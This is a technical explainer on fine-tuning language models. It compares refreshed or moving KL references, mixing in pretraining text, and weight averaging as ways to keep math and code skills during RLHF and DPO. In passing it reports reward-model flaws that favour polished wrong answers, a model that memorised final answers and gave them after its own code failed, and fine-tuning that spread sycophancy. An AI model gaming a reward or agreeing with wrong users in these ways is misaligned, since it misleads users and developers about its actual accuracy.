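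### Refreshing the reference each round

A developer can train in rounds and make each round's final policy the reference for the next, instead of using one reference for the whole run. In a long run, the penalty against a fixed reference grows as the policy improves and can eventually outweigh the reward. Resetting the reference brings the penalty back to zero and lets learning continue.

The cost follows from the optimal-policy formula. After one round the best policy is proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). If that becomes the new reference, the next round multiplies it by exp(r/β) again, and after k rounds

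π_k(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(k · r(x, y)/β)

So k rounds at β have the same effect as one round at β/k with the original reference, if each round reaches its optimum and the reward stays the same. The table shows this for the two-answer example at β = 1.

| Rounds | KL from the previous policy (nats) | KL from the SFT model (nats) | Accuracy when wrong answers score higher | Accuracy with the scores swapped |
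|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.031 | 0.03 | 48% | 71% |
| 2 | 0.030 | 0.12 | 36% | 80% |
| 3 | 0.025 | 0.25 | 25% | 87% |
| 5 | 0.014 | 0.53 | 11% | 95% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.86 | 1% | over 99% |

No round moves the policy by more than about 0.03 nats, and the later rounds appear to move it least. Together, though, ten rounds destroy its accuracy if the reward favours wrong answers and make it nearly perfect if the reward is correct.

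The best evidence for refreshing the reference model comes from a case where the reward was nearly right. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) trained Gemma 1.1 7B to solve math problems with a Python interpreter. In each of three rounds, they sampled 30 solutions per problem, checked the final answers, and applied a version of DPO to pairs of one right and one wrong solution. The two runs they compared both used β = 0.1.

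| Model | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 77.5 | 46.1 |
| Three rounds, fixed SFT reference | 79.9 | 48.0 |
| Three rounds, refreshed reference | 83.9 | 51.2 |

The refreshed run scored 81.5% on GSM8K after its first round, when its reference was still the SFT model. Oddly, the fixed run ended below that after three rounds. Keeping the policy close to the SFT model would explain slow progress but not a drop in accuracy, so some of the gap may be ordinary variation between runs.

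The choice of β still mattered with a refreshed reference. GSM8K accuracy was 81.7% at β = 0.01, 83.9% at 0.1 and 82.8% at 0.5. The smallest value gave the biggest gain in the first round, but Xiong and colleagues think the policy's outputs then lost variety too quickly to provide useful pairs for later rounds. The trained models had little advantage over the SFT model when each was allowed more than 16 attempts per problem. Training had mostly made them more reliable at problems they could already solve sometimes.

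A good reward and a refreshed reference do not guarantee progress. Xu and colleagues used a similar iterative DPO on APPS, with unit tests to label the programs. On the introductory problems, CodeLlama 34B's score fell from 38.6% to 34.2%, and CodeLlama 7B's fell from 30.0% to 20.9%. They sampled only five programs per problem, and when none was correct they used a solution from the dataset, which the model might never have written. Xiong and colleagues used only the model's own solutions. They also found that a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, 2.5 times the rate they chose for Gemma 1.1, made reasoning collapse within a few steps.

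### A moving average of the policy

A reference can also follow the policy gradually. After each update, or every few updates, the training code moves the reference's weights a small step towards the policy's:

θ_ref ← η · θ_ref + (1 − η) · θ

With η = 1 the reference never moves, and with η = 0 it copies the policy every time.

Xu and colleagues added a moving reference model to PPO on CodeLlama 34B as the last of three changes. The reward was 10 for a program that passed every test and 0 otherwise. The APPS columns show, for each difficulty level, the percentage of problems solved within five attempts. The CodeContests column shows the percentage solved within 1,000 attempts.

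| Training | APPS introductory | APPS interview | APPS competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 | 12.0 |
| Basic PPO | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 7.7 |
| + normalised advantages | 38.1 | 11.4 | 4.6 | 15.4 |
| + larger batches | 42.3 | 14.6 | 7.5 | 19.6 |
| + moving reference | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 | 21.4 |

The moving reference improved every score, but by much less than the other two changes did together. (Normalising the advantages means rescaling the estimates of how much better each answer was than expected.) Basic PPO halved the introductory score even though its reward was correct and its reference was fixed, so a developer who sees accuracy collapse should check the optimiser before blaming the reward or the reference.

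Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, made the same change to GRPO. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 40,000 math problems and tested it on six sets. Average accuracy rose from 43.0% to 50.3% with a fixed reference and to 52.8% with a moving one. The moving reference did better on all six sets, and also when the model had 16 attempts at each problem, so the gain in accuracy didn't reduce variety. They still needed a small positive β, because training collapsed without it.

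Their analysis of the training dynamics also shows why a moving reference can't limit total drift. Consider one direction in the space of weights, along which the reward keeps pushing with a constant gradient g. Let ε be the learning rate and λ the sensitivity of the policy's outputs to changes in that direction. The distance between the policy and its reference settles at

εg / (1 − η + εβλ)

With a fixed reference, η is 1 and the policy stops at a distance of g/(βλ). With η below 1, the gap also stops growing, but the reference keeps moving by a fraction 1 − η of the gap at each step, and the policy moves with it. If η = 0.99 and εβλ = 0.04, the policy drifts at a fifth of its speed without a penalty as long as the reward gradient persists, even though the measured KL from the reference stays constant.

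On separate tasks that involved answering questions with a search engine, Zhang and Ba got the best results with η = 0.99 and an update every ten steps. With these settings, a steadily moving policy would be about 1,000 steps ahead of its reference. WARP, a weight-averaging method that also uses a moving reference, scored well below ordinary GRPO on these tasks. Zhang and Ba attribute this to WARP penalising whole answers instead of individual tokens.

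### Moving references under a chat reward

In the experiments where a refreshed or moving reference improved math or code, the reward came from checking answers. The available results with a chat reward model measure the effect on chat but not on math or code. Xu and colleagues' moving reference raised a dialogue model's score from 0.716 to 0.718 on a reward model they had kept out of training. Yuan and colleagues found that TR-DPO, a form of DPO that updates its reference during training, scored higher than ordinary DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard for all four of their main starting models.

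According to Xiong and colleagues, a fixed reference should limit forgetting on tasks outside the training set, while a refreshed one allows more improvement on the tasks being trained. They trained on problems from GSM8K and MATH, so their tests covered only the improvement on trained tasks. For a model trained on chat, mathematics is outside the training set, so a fixed SFT reference is the safer default.

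Even a reward that checks answers can have flaws, and refreshing the reference model would make their effects worse. Xiong and colleagues noticed that their model sometimes memorised a final answer and gave it after its own code had failed, so they removed such solutions from the winning side of the pairs. Otherwise, each round would have made this behaviour more common, and the resulting model would have become the next reference.

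Developers who want to refresh the reference under a chat reward can test each new one on held-out math and code problems before adopting it. They should compare its accuracy with that of the original SFT model, because if each round may lose one point relative to the round before, ten rounds can lose ten points without failing a check. For the same reason, they should log the policy's KL from the SFT model, which the KL penalty no longer measures once the reference is refreshed or moving.

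## Does mixing in pretraining text preserve skills?

The KL penalty compares the policy with the reference model only on answers to the training prompts, no matter how accurate the reference model is. Developers can protect other skills more directly by continuing to train the policy on text that uses them. The best-known method is PPO-ptx, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT. It recovered most of the reading comprehension and translation performance that plain PPO had lost, but OpenAI published no math or code scores for it.

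### How PPO-ptx works

Ouyang and colleagues train the policy to maximise

E[ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ) ] + γ · E[ log π(z) ]

The first term averages the usual reward, with a KL penalty, over training prompts x and the policy's own answers y. The second term is the next-token objective from pretraining, averaged over passages z from the pretraining data and weighted by γ. With γ = 0, the method is ordinary PPO.

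For InstructGPT, β was 0.02 and γ was 27.8. For each minibatch of 64 sampled answers, the researchers drew 512 passages at random from GPT-3's training data, or eight per answer. The code computed the PPO gradient, then added the pretraining gradient multiplied by γ. Over 256,000 episodes, the policy trained on about two million passages.

This doubled the training time. With only four passages per answer, the policy's loss on pretraining text often rose during training, so it was still forgetting. Early tests with 32 passages gave somewhat better human ratings but took several times as long. Even so, the full PPO-ptx run for the 175-billion-parameter model took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

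The values of β and γ are hard to compare directly. If the training code averages log π(z) over tokens, as it often does, then at γ = 27.8 a rise of 0.01 nats per token in the loss on pretraining text lowers the objective by 0.28 reward points. At β = 0.02, 10 nats of drift on an answer lowers it by 0.2. The right γ, like the right β, depends on the scale of the reward, so 27.8 is not a good default for other projects.

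The added term is also a KL penalty of a kind. If D is the distribution of pretraining text, then

−E[ log π(z) ] = KL(D ‖ π) + entropy of D

The entropy of the old text's distribution, D, doesn't depend on the policy π, so maximising the likelihood of that text minimises KL(D ‖ π). Lambert makes the same point about supervised fine-tuning. This KL divergence runs in the opposite direction from the usual penalty, so it grows large when the policy makes a good answer that resembles something in the text very unlikely.

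### Reading and translation scores

The table shows the 175-billion-parameter models' scores. In the few-shot tests, the prompt included worked examples, and in the zero-shot tests it did not.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, few-shot | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, few-shot | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English, few-shot | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
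| SQuADv2, zero-shot | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP, zero-shot | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English, zero-shot | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

When prompts included worked examples, mixing in pretraining text recovered all of the performance lost on SQuADv2 and about three-quarters of that lost on DROP and translation. On HellaSwag, a common-sense test, few-shot accuracy was 79.1% for GPT-3, 75.9% after PPO alone, and 82.0% after PPO with the mix.

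Zero-shot DROP is the exception: PPO lost 14.4 points and the mix recovered only 2.1. The SFT model had already fallen to 15.8, although with worked examples it scored slightly above GPT-3. It could still answer the questions, so the zero-shot loss may have more to do with how it phrased its answers. DROP compares the words of an answer with a short target such as "25 to 44", so a wordier reply scores lower. Training on random web text would not do much to correct that.

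(The SFT column shows a separate baseline, not the model from which PPO started. Both PPO and PPO-ptx started from a model whose supervised fine-tuning already included 10% pretraining text. Plain PPO still lost a lot, so replaying old text in the earlier stage was not enough.)

The pretraining mix helped smaller models less when prompts had no worked examples. On zero-shot SQuADv2, the 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 45.4 with PPO and 45.5 with PPO-ptx, and the 6-billion-parameter model scored 47.4 and 47.2. GPT-3 models of the same sizes scored 52.0 and 58.7. Longer training also weakened the protection, as in the 512,000-episode run described earlier.

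Human ratings hardly changed when Ouyang and colleagues mixed pretraining text into PPO, a method they call PPO-ptx, but truthfulness fell. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the smallest model's share of truthful and informative answers fell from 52% with PPO to 29% with PPO-ptx. For the largest model it fell from 75% to 69%. Pretraining text can restore a model's earlier behavior as well as its skills. On CrowS-Pairs, a bias test that measures how evenly a model divides its probability between two versions of a sentence, the smallest model scored 0.448 before fine-tuning, 0.355 after PPO and 0.448 with PPO-ptx.

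### Why a stronger KL penalty did not work as well

Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether a stronger KL penalty could preserve skills in place of pretraining text. They used the 1.3-billion-parameter model and measured its scores on SQuADv2 and DROP and its reward on held-out prompts.

They first varied γ, and both reading scores recovered at values of 20 or more. The reward fell as γ grew, but a value of 27.8 lowered it only slightly and worked for all three model sizes. Then they set γ to zero and raised β as far as 2.0, a hundred times its usual value, with the pretrained GPT-3 as the reference. The reward dropped sharply and the reading scores never fully recovered. Using the policy's starting point as the reference gave similar results.

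A model with only two weights, u and v, shows how this can happen. Suppose its chat answers depend only on u, while its translations depend on 0.6u + 0.8v. Chat training raises u by 1, which shifts the translations by 0.6. A KL penalty on chat answers can halve that shift only by halving the change in u, which also halves the improvement in chat. If the training data includes translations, the pretraining term can lower v by 0.75. This returns the translations to where they were (0.6 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0) and keeps the full improvement in chat.

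The penalty also does nothing to v, because v has no effect on chat answers. If supervised fine-tuning had already moved v, a penalty towards GPT-3 on chat prompts would never move it back. A real model has billions of weights and its skills overlap in much more complicated ways, but the example fits both sweeps. The KL penalty protects skills outside the training prompts only by making the policy change less overall, while mixing in pretraining text can change the direction in which the policy moves.

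Some evidence suggests that limiting how much the model changes overall may be enough to preserve its skills. *RL's Razor* (2025) trained small networks on an image task and found that forgetting closely followed the KL divergence from the original model. Lambert describes this KL, measured on the new task's data, as a predictor of forgetting that takes little compute. If that held in general, a low KL on chat prompts would indicate that math accuracy was preserved too.

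Larger models have given less consistent results. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two datasets and checked for forgetting on MATH and an instruction-following test. More drift went with more forgetting on one dataset, but the relationship was often reversed on the other. Each correlation used only six data points, too few to rule out a link between drift and forgetting, but the mixed results make low drift a poor substitute for testing math.

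### Mixing in data or penalising drift on it

InstructGPT applied its KL penalty to chat prompts and its pretraining term to other text, so comparing the two changed both the method and the data. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues separated these effects by applying both methods to the same data. They wanted to keep a model well behaved while it learned something new, which is the reverse of protecting math during chat training.

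In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice and tried to stop the bad behaviour from spreading to other subjects. Mixing about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers into the training data made behaviour on other subjects slightly worse. Giving the examples more weight helped, but it interfered with the medical training. A KL penalty towards the original model, computed on the same examples, gave a better trade-off between limiting the spread and learning the medical task.

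The other experiment taught Gemma 2B to find greatest common divisors. In the training conversations, users who proposed an answer were always right. The model improved at arithmetic but also began to agree with users who were wrong, even about capital cities and medicine. The KL penalty again looked promising. Gradient projection did best, although results varied widely across six seeds. It removes from each update the component along the gradient of the protected data, much as lowering v did in the two-weight example.

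The choice of data seems to matter more than the choice between a likelihood term and a KL penalty, which would explain the apparent conflict with InstructGPT. A KL penalty worked well when Azarbal and colleagues computed it on examples of the behaviour they wanted to keep, but poorly when OpenAI computed it on chat prompts to try to preserve reading and translation skills.

The amount of data matters too. Azarbal and colleagues found that the model overfitted to their small set of examples. Memorising examples keeps lowering a next-token loss, but it doesn't lower a KL penalty, which is already zero at the original model and grows only as the policy moves away. The KL penalty also compares probabilities for every possible next token, so each example provides more information. OpenAI used two million passages, so memorisation was less of a risk. A developer with only a few hundred trusted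 math solutions may do better to apply a KL penalty on them than to train on them again, although neither experiment tested this for math under a chat reward.

### What a mix for math and code would need

Ouyang and colleagues examined coding only in a few hand-picked examples, such as explaining what a list does in a short program. Their closest test to mathematics is DROP. The conclusions below are therefore inferred from reading and translation results, small experiments and arithmetic.

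The pretraining mix probably needs much more math and code than a random sample of the web would contain. If code made up 1% of the corpus, a minibatch of 512 passages would include about five passages of code. Those five would carry 1% of the pretraining term's weight, and their average gradient would be about ten times as noisy as the average over all 512. The total loss on old text could hold steady while the loss on code rose. Tracking the loss separately for math, code and everything else would reveal this.

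The mixed-in text also needs to cover the particular skills at risk. Azarbal and colleagues taught Gemma 2 2B a rule for colouring points that applied to trigger words from several categories. They then trained it to reverse the colours for words for positive emotions, and its accuracy on every other category fell to zero. Adding one word from another category to the training data restored accuracy on that word but did little for most others. Adding five words from that category began to help other categories too. Words for negative emotions, which are close in meaning to the retrained words, recovered most slowly. This was a toy task, but it suggests that a few algebra problems may not protect geometry, let alone Python.

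The format of the replayed data also matters. Replaying source files keeps the model assigning high probability to source files, but HumanEval requires a working function, and users request one in ordinary conversation. The zero-shot DROP scores suggest that a model can retain a skill and still score lower when the prompt doesn't show it how to answer. Including some worked solutions and programs in the same chat format as the tests should help.

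A model can assign high probability to correct text overall and still give wrong answers. Suppose a 200-token solution depends on one token, and training halves that token's probability from 90% to 45%. Accuracy on the problem could also halve, but the average loss rises by only 0.0035 nats per token. With a pretraining coefficient of γ = 27.8 and a token-averaged loss, this lowers the training objective by about 0.1 reward points, and a polished wrong answer could easily raise the reward by that much.

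Mixing in pretraining text can also counteract a reward that is higher for wrong answers, if some of the text is close enough to the problem. In the earlier two-answer example, the reference model is right 60% of the time and polished wrong answers score half a point more than correct ones. If the mix includes a correct solution to that problem, it adds γ · log(accuracy) to the objective. The table gives the accuracy at which training would then settle.

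| γ | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 46% | 28% |
| 0.25 | 57% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 82% |

These values of γ are on the example's own scale and can't be compared with 27.8. A small likelihood term prevents the collapse at β = 0.1 because log(accuracy) falls without limit as accuracy approaches zero. At γ = 0.5, the weaker KL penalty gives higher accuracy because the penalty now pulls accuracy down towards the reference's 60%. This is the most favourable case, since text about other problems would help less, and text with no bearing on the problem would leave accuracy at the values in the first row.

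The pretraining passages have to be correct. Web pages contain wrong solutions and broken programs, and the likelihood term makes those more probable too. Ouyang and colleagues suggest filtering the pretraining mix to reduce toxic output, and the same approach could remove code that fails its tests.

### Likelihood terms in DPO

A likelihood term can also fix the weakness in DPO described earlier, which lets the chosen answer become less likely as long as the rejected one falls faster. Lambert gives the remedy that Pang and colleagues used in 2024:

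L = L_DPO + α · L_NLL

L_NLL is the negative log-likelihood of the chosen answer, and α is its weight.

Suppose the chosen answer is a correct 100-token solution. During training, its log-probability falls from −20 to −30, while that of the rejected answer falls from −22 to −72. The gap grows by 40 nats, so at β = 0.1 the DPO loss drops from 0.69 to 0.02, even though the correct solution is now about 22,000 times less likely. The lost probability has gone to answers that the dataset may not contain. L_NLL, averaged over tokens, rises from 0.2 to 0.3. With α = 1, that increase is about five times as large as the remaining DPO loss, so training would push the correct solution's probability back up.

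Gemma 3 4B lost most of its math accuracy in Leng and colleagues' runs without a term of this kind.

PPO-ptx and the DPO term both make fixed text more likely, but they protect different skills. The DPO term uses the chosen answers from the preference data. If no preference pair involves code, the term protects code only indirectly, by limiting one way DPO can damage the model. If annotators chose a polished but wrong solution, the term makes that solution more likely. A developer who wants to preserve older skills can instead apply the same loss to trusted math and code solutions, which requires extra training computation.

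### Use in later models

Some later chat models also used PPO-ptx. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues included a pretraining loss in their recipe for stable PPO to reduce the alignment tax. They tested a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model on C-Eval, a set of about 13,000 multiple-choice questions in 52 subjects. PPO lowered the model's scores, and the pretraining loss made the decline smaller. This extends the InstructGPT result to another language and a broader range of knowledge, but multiple-choice questions are a weak test of whether a model can still write a proof or a program.

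Many developers lack the original pretraining corpus, and replaying it lengthens training for those who have it. Lin and colleagues compared replay with weight averaging, which requires much less compute; the next section covers their results. Lambert lists pretraining gradients among several additions to RLHF and says that developers mostly dropped such additions in the next generation of models.

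Moonshot AI used the idea again in 2025 for Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters. Its reinforcement learning covered math, code and other tasks with checkable answers, as well as open-ended tasks on which the model judged its own responses. The developers added what they called a PTX loss on a set of hand-selected, high-quality examples, to keep the model from forgetting that material and from overfitting to the limited set of tasks in its reinforcement learning. They said the loss substantially improved generalisation across domains but gave no figure.

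Kimi K2 is weak evidence that mixing in data protects math from a chat reward, because its training rewarded correct math and code directly. Its choice of data is more informative. OpenAI drew passages at random from the pretraining corpus, while Moonshot chose examples by hand. Choosing by hand makes it easier to include a rare skill and leave out bad text, but a small set is easier to overfit, as Azarbal and colleagues found with their 300 examples.

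Moonshot may have dropped the PTX loss since then. The reinforcement learning objective in *Kimi K2.5* (2026) combines a reward with a penalty on drift from the policy that generated the samples, and it has no PTX term. The omission isn't conclusive, because the main equation for Kimi K2 also had no PTX term, and Moonshot described the loss separately as an addition to it.

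## Does averaging the trained weights with earlier ones recover accuracy?

Weight averaging needs neither the old text nor the longer training that replay does. As described earlier, it combines the parameters from before RLHF, θ₀, with those from after it, θ:

(1 − α)θ₀ + αθ

The averaged model equals the SFT model at α = 0 and the RLHF model at α = 1. In the broadest comparison so far, averaging beat nearly every other method at preserving accuracy on reading, translation and common-sense tasks. The evidence for math and code is more limited and more mixed, partly because preference training had often improved those scores and averaging reversed some of the improvement.

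### Why two networks can be averaged

Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually produces a network that doesn't work. Suppose a network has two hidden units. The first outputs x when x is positive and zero otherwise, the second does the same for −x, and the network subtracts the second from the first, so its output is always x. Another network has the same two units in the opposite order and also always outputs x. Averaging the two networks makes every weight zero, so the output is always zero.

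Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network mostly avoid this problem because fine-tuning rarely moves a unit's function to a different unit. *WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) relies on linear mode connectivity, which means that performance tends to stay high along the straight line between the weights of two such models. This is an empirical finding, not a theorem, so the averaged model still has to be tested.

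Good performance along the line doesn't by itself make averaging worthwhile. If reward and lost skill both grew in proportion to α, halving one would halve the other. The hope is that drift shrinks faster than reward. For small changes in the weights, Zhang and Ba use the approximation

KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

where δ is the change in weights and F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly each direction in weight space affects the policy's outputs. Multiplying δ by α multiplies the KL by α², while the reward gain shrinks only by about α. At α = 0.3, the model would keep roughly 30% of the reward gain and 9% of the KL. Ramé and colleagues found the same pattern in practice: moving back towards the starting model reduced KL proportionally more than it reduced reward.

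Stopping early also gives up some reward to reduce KL, so averaging needs a further advantage to beat it. Averaging may remove more of the random movement in the weights for the same loss of useful movement. Suppose each step of a 100-step run moves the weights 1 unit in a direction that raises the reward and 10 units in a random direction. Random steps partly cancel, so the full run moves the weights 100 units in the useful direction and about 100 in random ones. Stopping at step 20 leaves 20 useful units and about 45 random ones. Averaging the finished model with the starting weights at α = 0.2 scales both down to 20 units.

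Real training is much less tidy, but this example fits two of Ramé and colleagues' results. Interpolating from a finished policy gave a better trade-off between reward and KL than using checkpoints from during training. Training for longer also helped at low KL, as long as they then used a smaller interpolation ratio. In the example, 200 steps with α = 0.1 would leave the same 20 useful units but only 14 random ones.

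### Averaging when the reward favours wrong answers

The useful direction in that example is the one that raises the proxy reward, which may also make wrong answers more common. To see what averaging does then, suppose that moving along the line changes the model's log-probabilities in a straight line too, apart from the rescaling that makes probabilities add up to 1. The averaged policy is then

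π_α(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1−α) · π(y|x)^α

If training had reached the best possible policy, proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β), averaging at α would give a policy approximately proportional to π_ref · exp(αr/β). Averaging would then have approximately the same effect as training with a KL coefficient of β/α.

The table applies this to the earlier example with three kinds of answer. In that example, the reference policy is right 50% of the time and the reward model overrates a rare, polished wrong answer. The policy was trained at β = 0.1.

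| α | Equivalent β | Accuracy | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (SFT model) | – | 50% | 0.58 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 67% | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 72% | 1.01 |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 57% | 1.20 |
| 1 (RLHF model) | 0.1 | 6% | 1.47 |

An averaged model can therefore be more accurate than either of the original models. But in the two-answer example, where the reward model prefers the only wrong answer, averaging at α = 0.2 would raise accuracy from 1% to only 36%, and no ratio would raise it above the SFT model's 60%.

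On this view, averaging is a convenient way to choose β after training and would do no better than a well-tuned penalty. But averaging could do better on skills that the training prompts don't exercise, because it moves every weight the same fraction of the way back to its earlier value, including weights that a KL penalty on chat prompts doesn't constrain.

### The comparison on OpenLLaMA-3B

Lin and colleagues chose OpenLLaMA-3B partly because its pretraining data is public, so they could test replay. They fine-tuned it on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, to produce θ₀. For the main experiments, they then used rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which the model learns from its own highest-scoring answers.

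To compare protections on the same data, they ran this training until the reward levelled off and saved the best answers along the way. They then returned to θ₀ and trained on the saved answers again with each protection in turn. The KL penalty needed a separate comparison with PPO.

| Rival method | How it limits change | Settings tried |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Keeps a checkpoint from before the end | 4 checkpoints |
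| L1 and L2 penalties | Penalise the distance between the new and old weights | 5 strengths each |
| LoRA | Trains small add-on matrices instead of the full weights | Ranks from 16 to 512 |
| Knowledge distillation | Penalises squared differences between the new and old models' outputs | 3 strengths |
| KL penalty, with PPO | Penalises drift from θ₀ on sampled answers | β = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 |
| Replay | Adds pretraining text to the training data | 0.25 to 4 times as much as the RLHF data |

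All of these methods reduced the alignment tax but also lowered the reward somewhat. Averaging had a better trade-off than nearly all the others across their settings. A larger KL penalty preserved more skill, but averaging preserved more at the same reward.

The KL comparison is probably the least fair to the rival method. PPO was unstable in these experiments, so Lin and colleagues tested only three values of β. Across more than 20 runs, models trained with β below 0.05 collapsed before reaching their best reward, and some collapsed models refused to answer or stopped mid-sentence. Averaging also has an advantage here because a developer can try dozens of ratios on one finished model, while each new β requires another training run.

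Replay beat averaging on reading comprehension but did worse on common sense and translation, even with four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data. The RLHF data had 400 million tokens, so the largest replay set had 1.6 billion, about 0.13% of a 1.2-trillion-token corpus. Lin and colleagues give coverage figures of 0.01% and 0.03%, which don't match those token counts. They suggest that such a small sample contained too little text for some skills. They drew the text at random, so a hand-picked set might do better.

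These were the same reading, translation and common-sense tests as in the training curves described earlier, so none covered math or code. Translation scores can't show whether averaging preserves algebra equally well, because one wrong token can ruin a long calculation, while a translation with one poor word still earns most of its marks.

### Which way α runs

Lin and colleagues recommend α = 0.2, which they say reduces the alignment tax without hurting alignment performance. In every formula they give, α multiplies the RLHF weights, so the recommended model is 80% SFT and 20% RLHF.

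That is surprising, because α = 0.2 undoes four-fifths of the change in the weights, supposedly without lowering reward. The claim would be easier to believe if 0.2 were the share of the SFT model. But Ramé and colleagues also found a small share of the trained weights useful, and normally kept 30% when preparing a model for another round of training. A developer should still treat 0.2 as one point in a sweep from 0 to 1, and check that the code gives the SFT model at α = 0. If the two models were swapped by mistake, α = 0.2 would keep 80% of the RLHF change.

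### Averaging some layers more than others

To explain why averaging might improve two skills at once, Lin and colleagues use a simplified classifier. Each of two models relies on n features of the input, each feature fails with probability p, and the models have n_o features in common. If the two tasks use the same labels, averaging changes accuracy from

F((1 − p)√n) to F( √2 · (1 − p) · n / √(n + n_o) )

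where F is an increasing function. The averaged model is as accurate as a single model with 2n²/(n + n_o) features. With n = 20 and no overlap, that is 40 features. If the models share 10 features it is about 27, and if they share all 20 there is no gain. Features that fail independently can cover for one another, so combining two different sets makes the result more reliable.

If the tasks have no labels in common, the theory predicts that averaging neither helps nor hurts, so it can't explain why averaging lowered reward in the experiments. It also covers only a classifier with a single layer of features and an equal mix of the two models. It gives a reason to expect gains where chat and older skills rely on similar features, but it doesn't predict which mixing ratio will work.

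Lin and colleagues expected those similarities to be greatest near the input, where a transformer represents words and simple patterns. To test this, they divided OpenLLaMA's 26 layers into three parts and averaged one part at a time, leaving the rest of the RLHF model unchanged. Averaging layers 1 to 8 improved both the reward and the benchmark scores. The improvement also appeared in models trained with DPO and PPO.

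This led them to a layer-wise method, heterogeneous model averaging, which gives each part its own ratio:

θ_avg^[k] = α_k θ^[k] + (1 − α_k) θ₀^[k]

The individual ratios change to raise the reward, but their average is meant to stay at a chosen α so that the amount of forgetting stays similar. Because searching for the ratios with reinforcement learning would be cumbersome, Lin and colleagues sample answers from the RLHF model, keep about 2,000 with high rewards, and choose the ratios that make those answers most likely. The search uses no benchmark data. Dividing the model into three parts worked slightly better than six or nine, apparently because more ratios made it easier to overfit the reward at the expense of reading comprehension.

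They then applied the method at α = 0.2 to two public chat models trained with DPO. GPT-4 judged the AlpacaEval 2 answers.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Reading | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10 | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| with layer-wise averaging | 9.32 | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3 | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
| with layer-wise averaging | 11.5 | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

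Every score rose, but most rose only slightly. Reading scores rose by about 1.4 points on both models. The win rates are less convincing, because Lu and colleagues estimate that inconsistent judging alone gives length-corrected AlpacaEval scores a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. The table also has no row for ordinary averaging, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from using different ratios across layers and how much from averaging at all. In a separate comparison on Zephyr-7B-β, with a public preference model as the judge, the layer-wise version beat ordinary averaging.

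Ratios tuned on one benchmark may not protect other abilities. Lin and colleagues also tried AdaMerging, an existing method that sets a ratio for each layer, but tuning it on reading comprehension did little to preserve common sense. A developer who tunes 26 ratios on GSM8K could likewise score well there and still lose accuracy on code.

### Math and code after merging

Lu and colleagues applied DPO to three SFT or instruction-tuned models, merged each trained model with the model it started from, and measured math and code performance. The math score averages results on GSM8K, 101 arithmetic problems from Math401, and 250 problems from Math23K, a set of Chinese word problems. The code score averages results on HumanEval, MBPP, CodeApex, and 600 data-science problems from DS1000.

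In the tables, "AdamW" is ordinary DPO training at β = 0.1, named after the optimiser. "Tuned β" is the same training with the best β found in a search, and "linear merging" takes a single weighted average after training. OnDARE, covered next, merges during training.

| Method | Qwen1.5-1.8B: math / code | Qwen1.5-7B: math / code | Llama-3-8B: math / code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 37.3 / 7.8 | 65.5 / 23.0 | 67.8 / 39.5 |
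| AdamW | 37.8 / 8.4 | 69.3 / 22.1 | 68.3 / 39.3 |
| Tuned β | 37.5 / 8.4 | 67.4 / 23.0 | 70.2 / 38.5 |
| Linear merging | 36.1 / 8.4 | 68.1 / 24.0 | 67.2 / 39.1 |
| OnDARE | 36.5 / 7.8 | 69.4 / 22.9 | 68.4 / 38.0 |

| Method | Qwen1.5-1.8B: MT-Bench / AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen1.5-7B: MT-Bench / AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3-8B: MT-Bench / AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 4.37 / 3.99 | 6.97 / 10.71 | 7.97 / 22.92 |
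| AdamW | 4.59 / 4.79 | 7.18 / 11.66 | 8.04 / 24.10 |
| Tuned β | 4.59 / 4.81 | 6.95 / 11.74 | 8.12 / 23.08 |
| Linear merging | 4.56 / 3.83 | 6.90 / 10.01 | 8.15 / 24.12 |
| OnDARE | 4.83 / 4.84 | 7.30 / 11.94 | 8.23 / 24.94 |

In Lu and colleagues' experiments, linear merging scored lower on math than plain DPO for all three models, as did two more elaborate merging methods, DARE and TIES. They conclude that one-off merging restores skills but worsens chat quality, and the math scores don't support the claim about skills. DPO had raised the math averages of all three models, by 3.8 points for Qwen1.5-7B, so there was no loss to repair, and moving back towards the earlier model most likely removed some of the gain.

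Some of the apparent losses are tiny. Llama's math average fell by 1.1 points after linear merging, although its GSM8K score rose slightly. The whole decline comes from three problems in Math401 and two in Math23K, which affect the average this much because it gives those small samples the same weight as the full GSM8K test.

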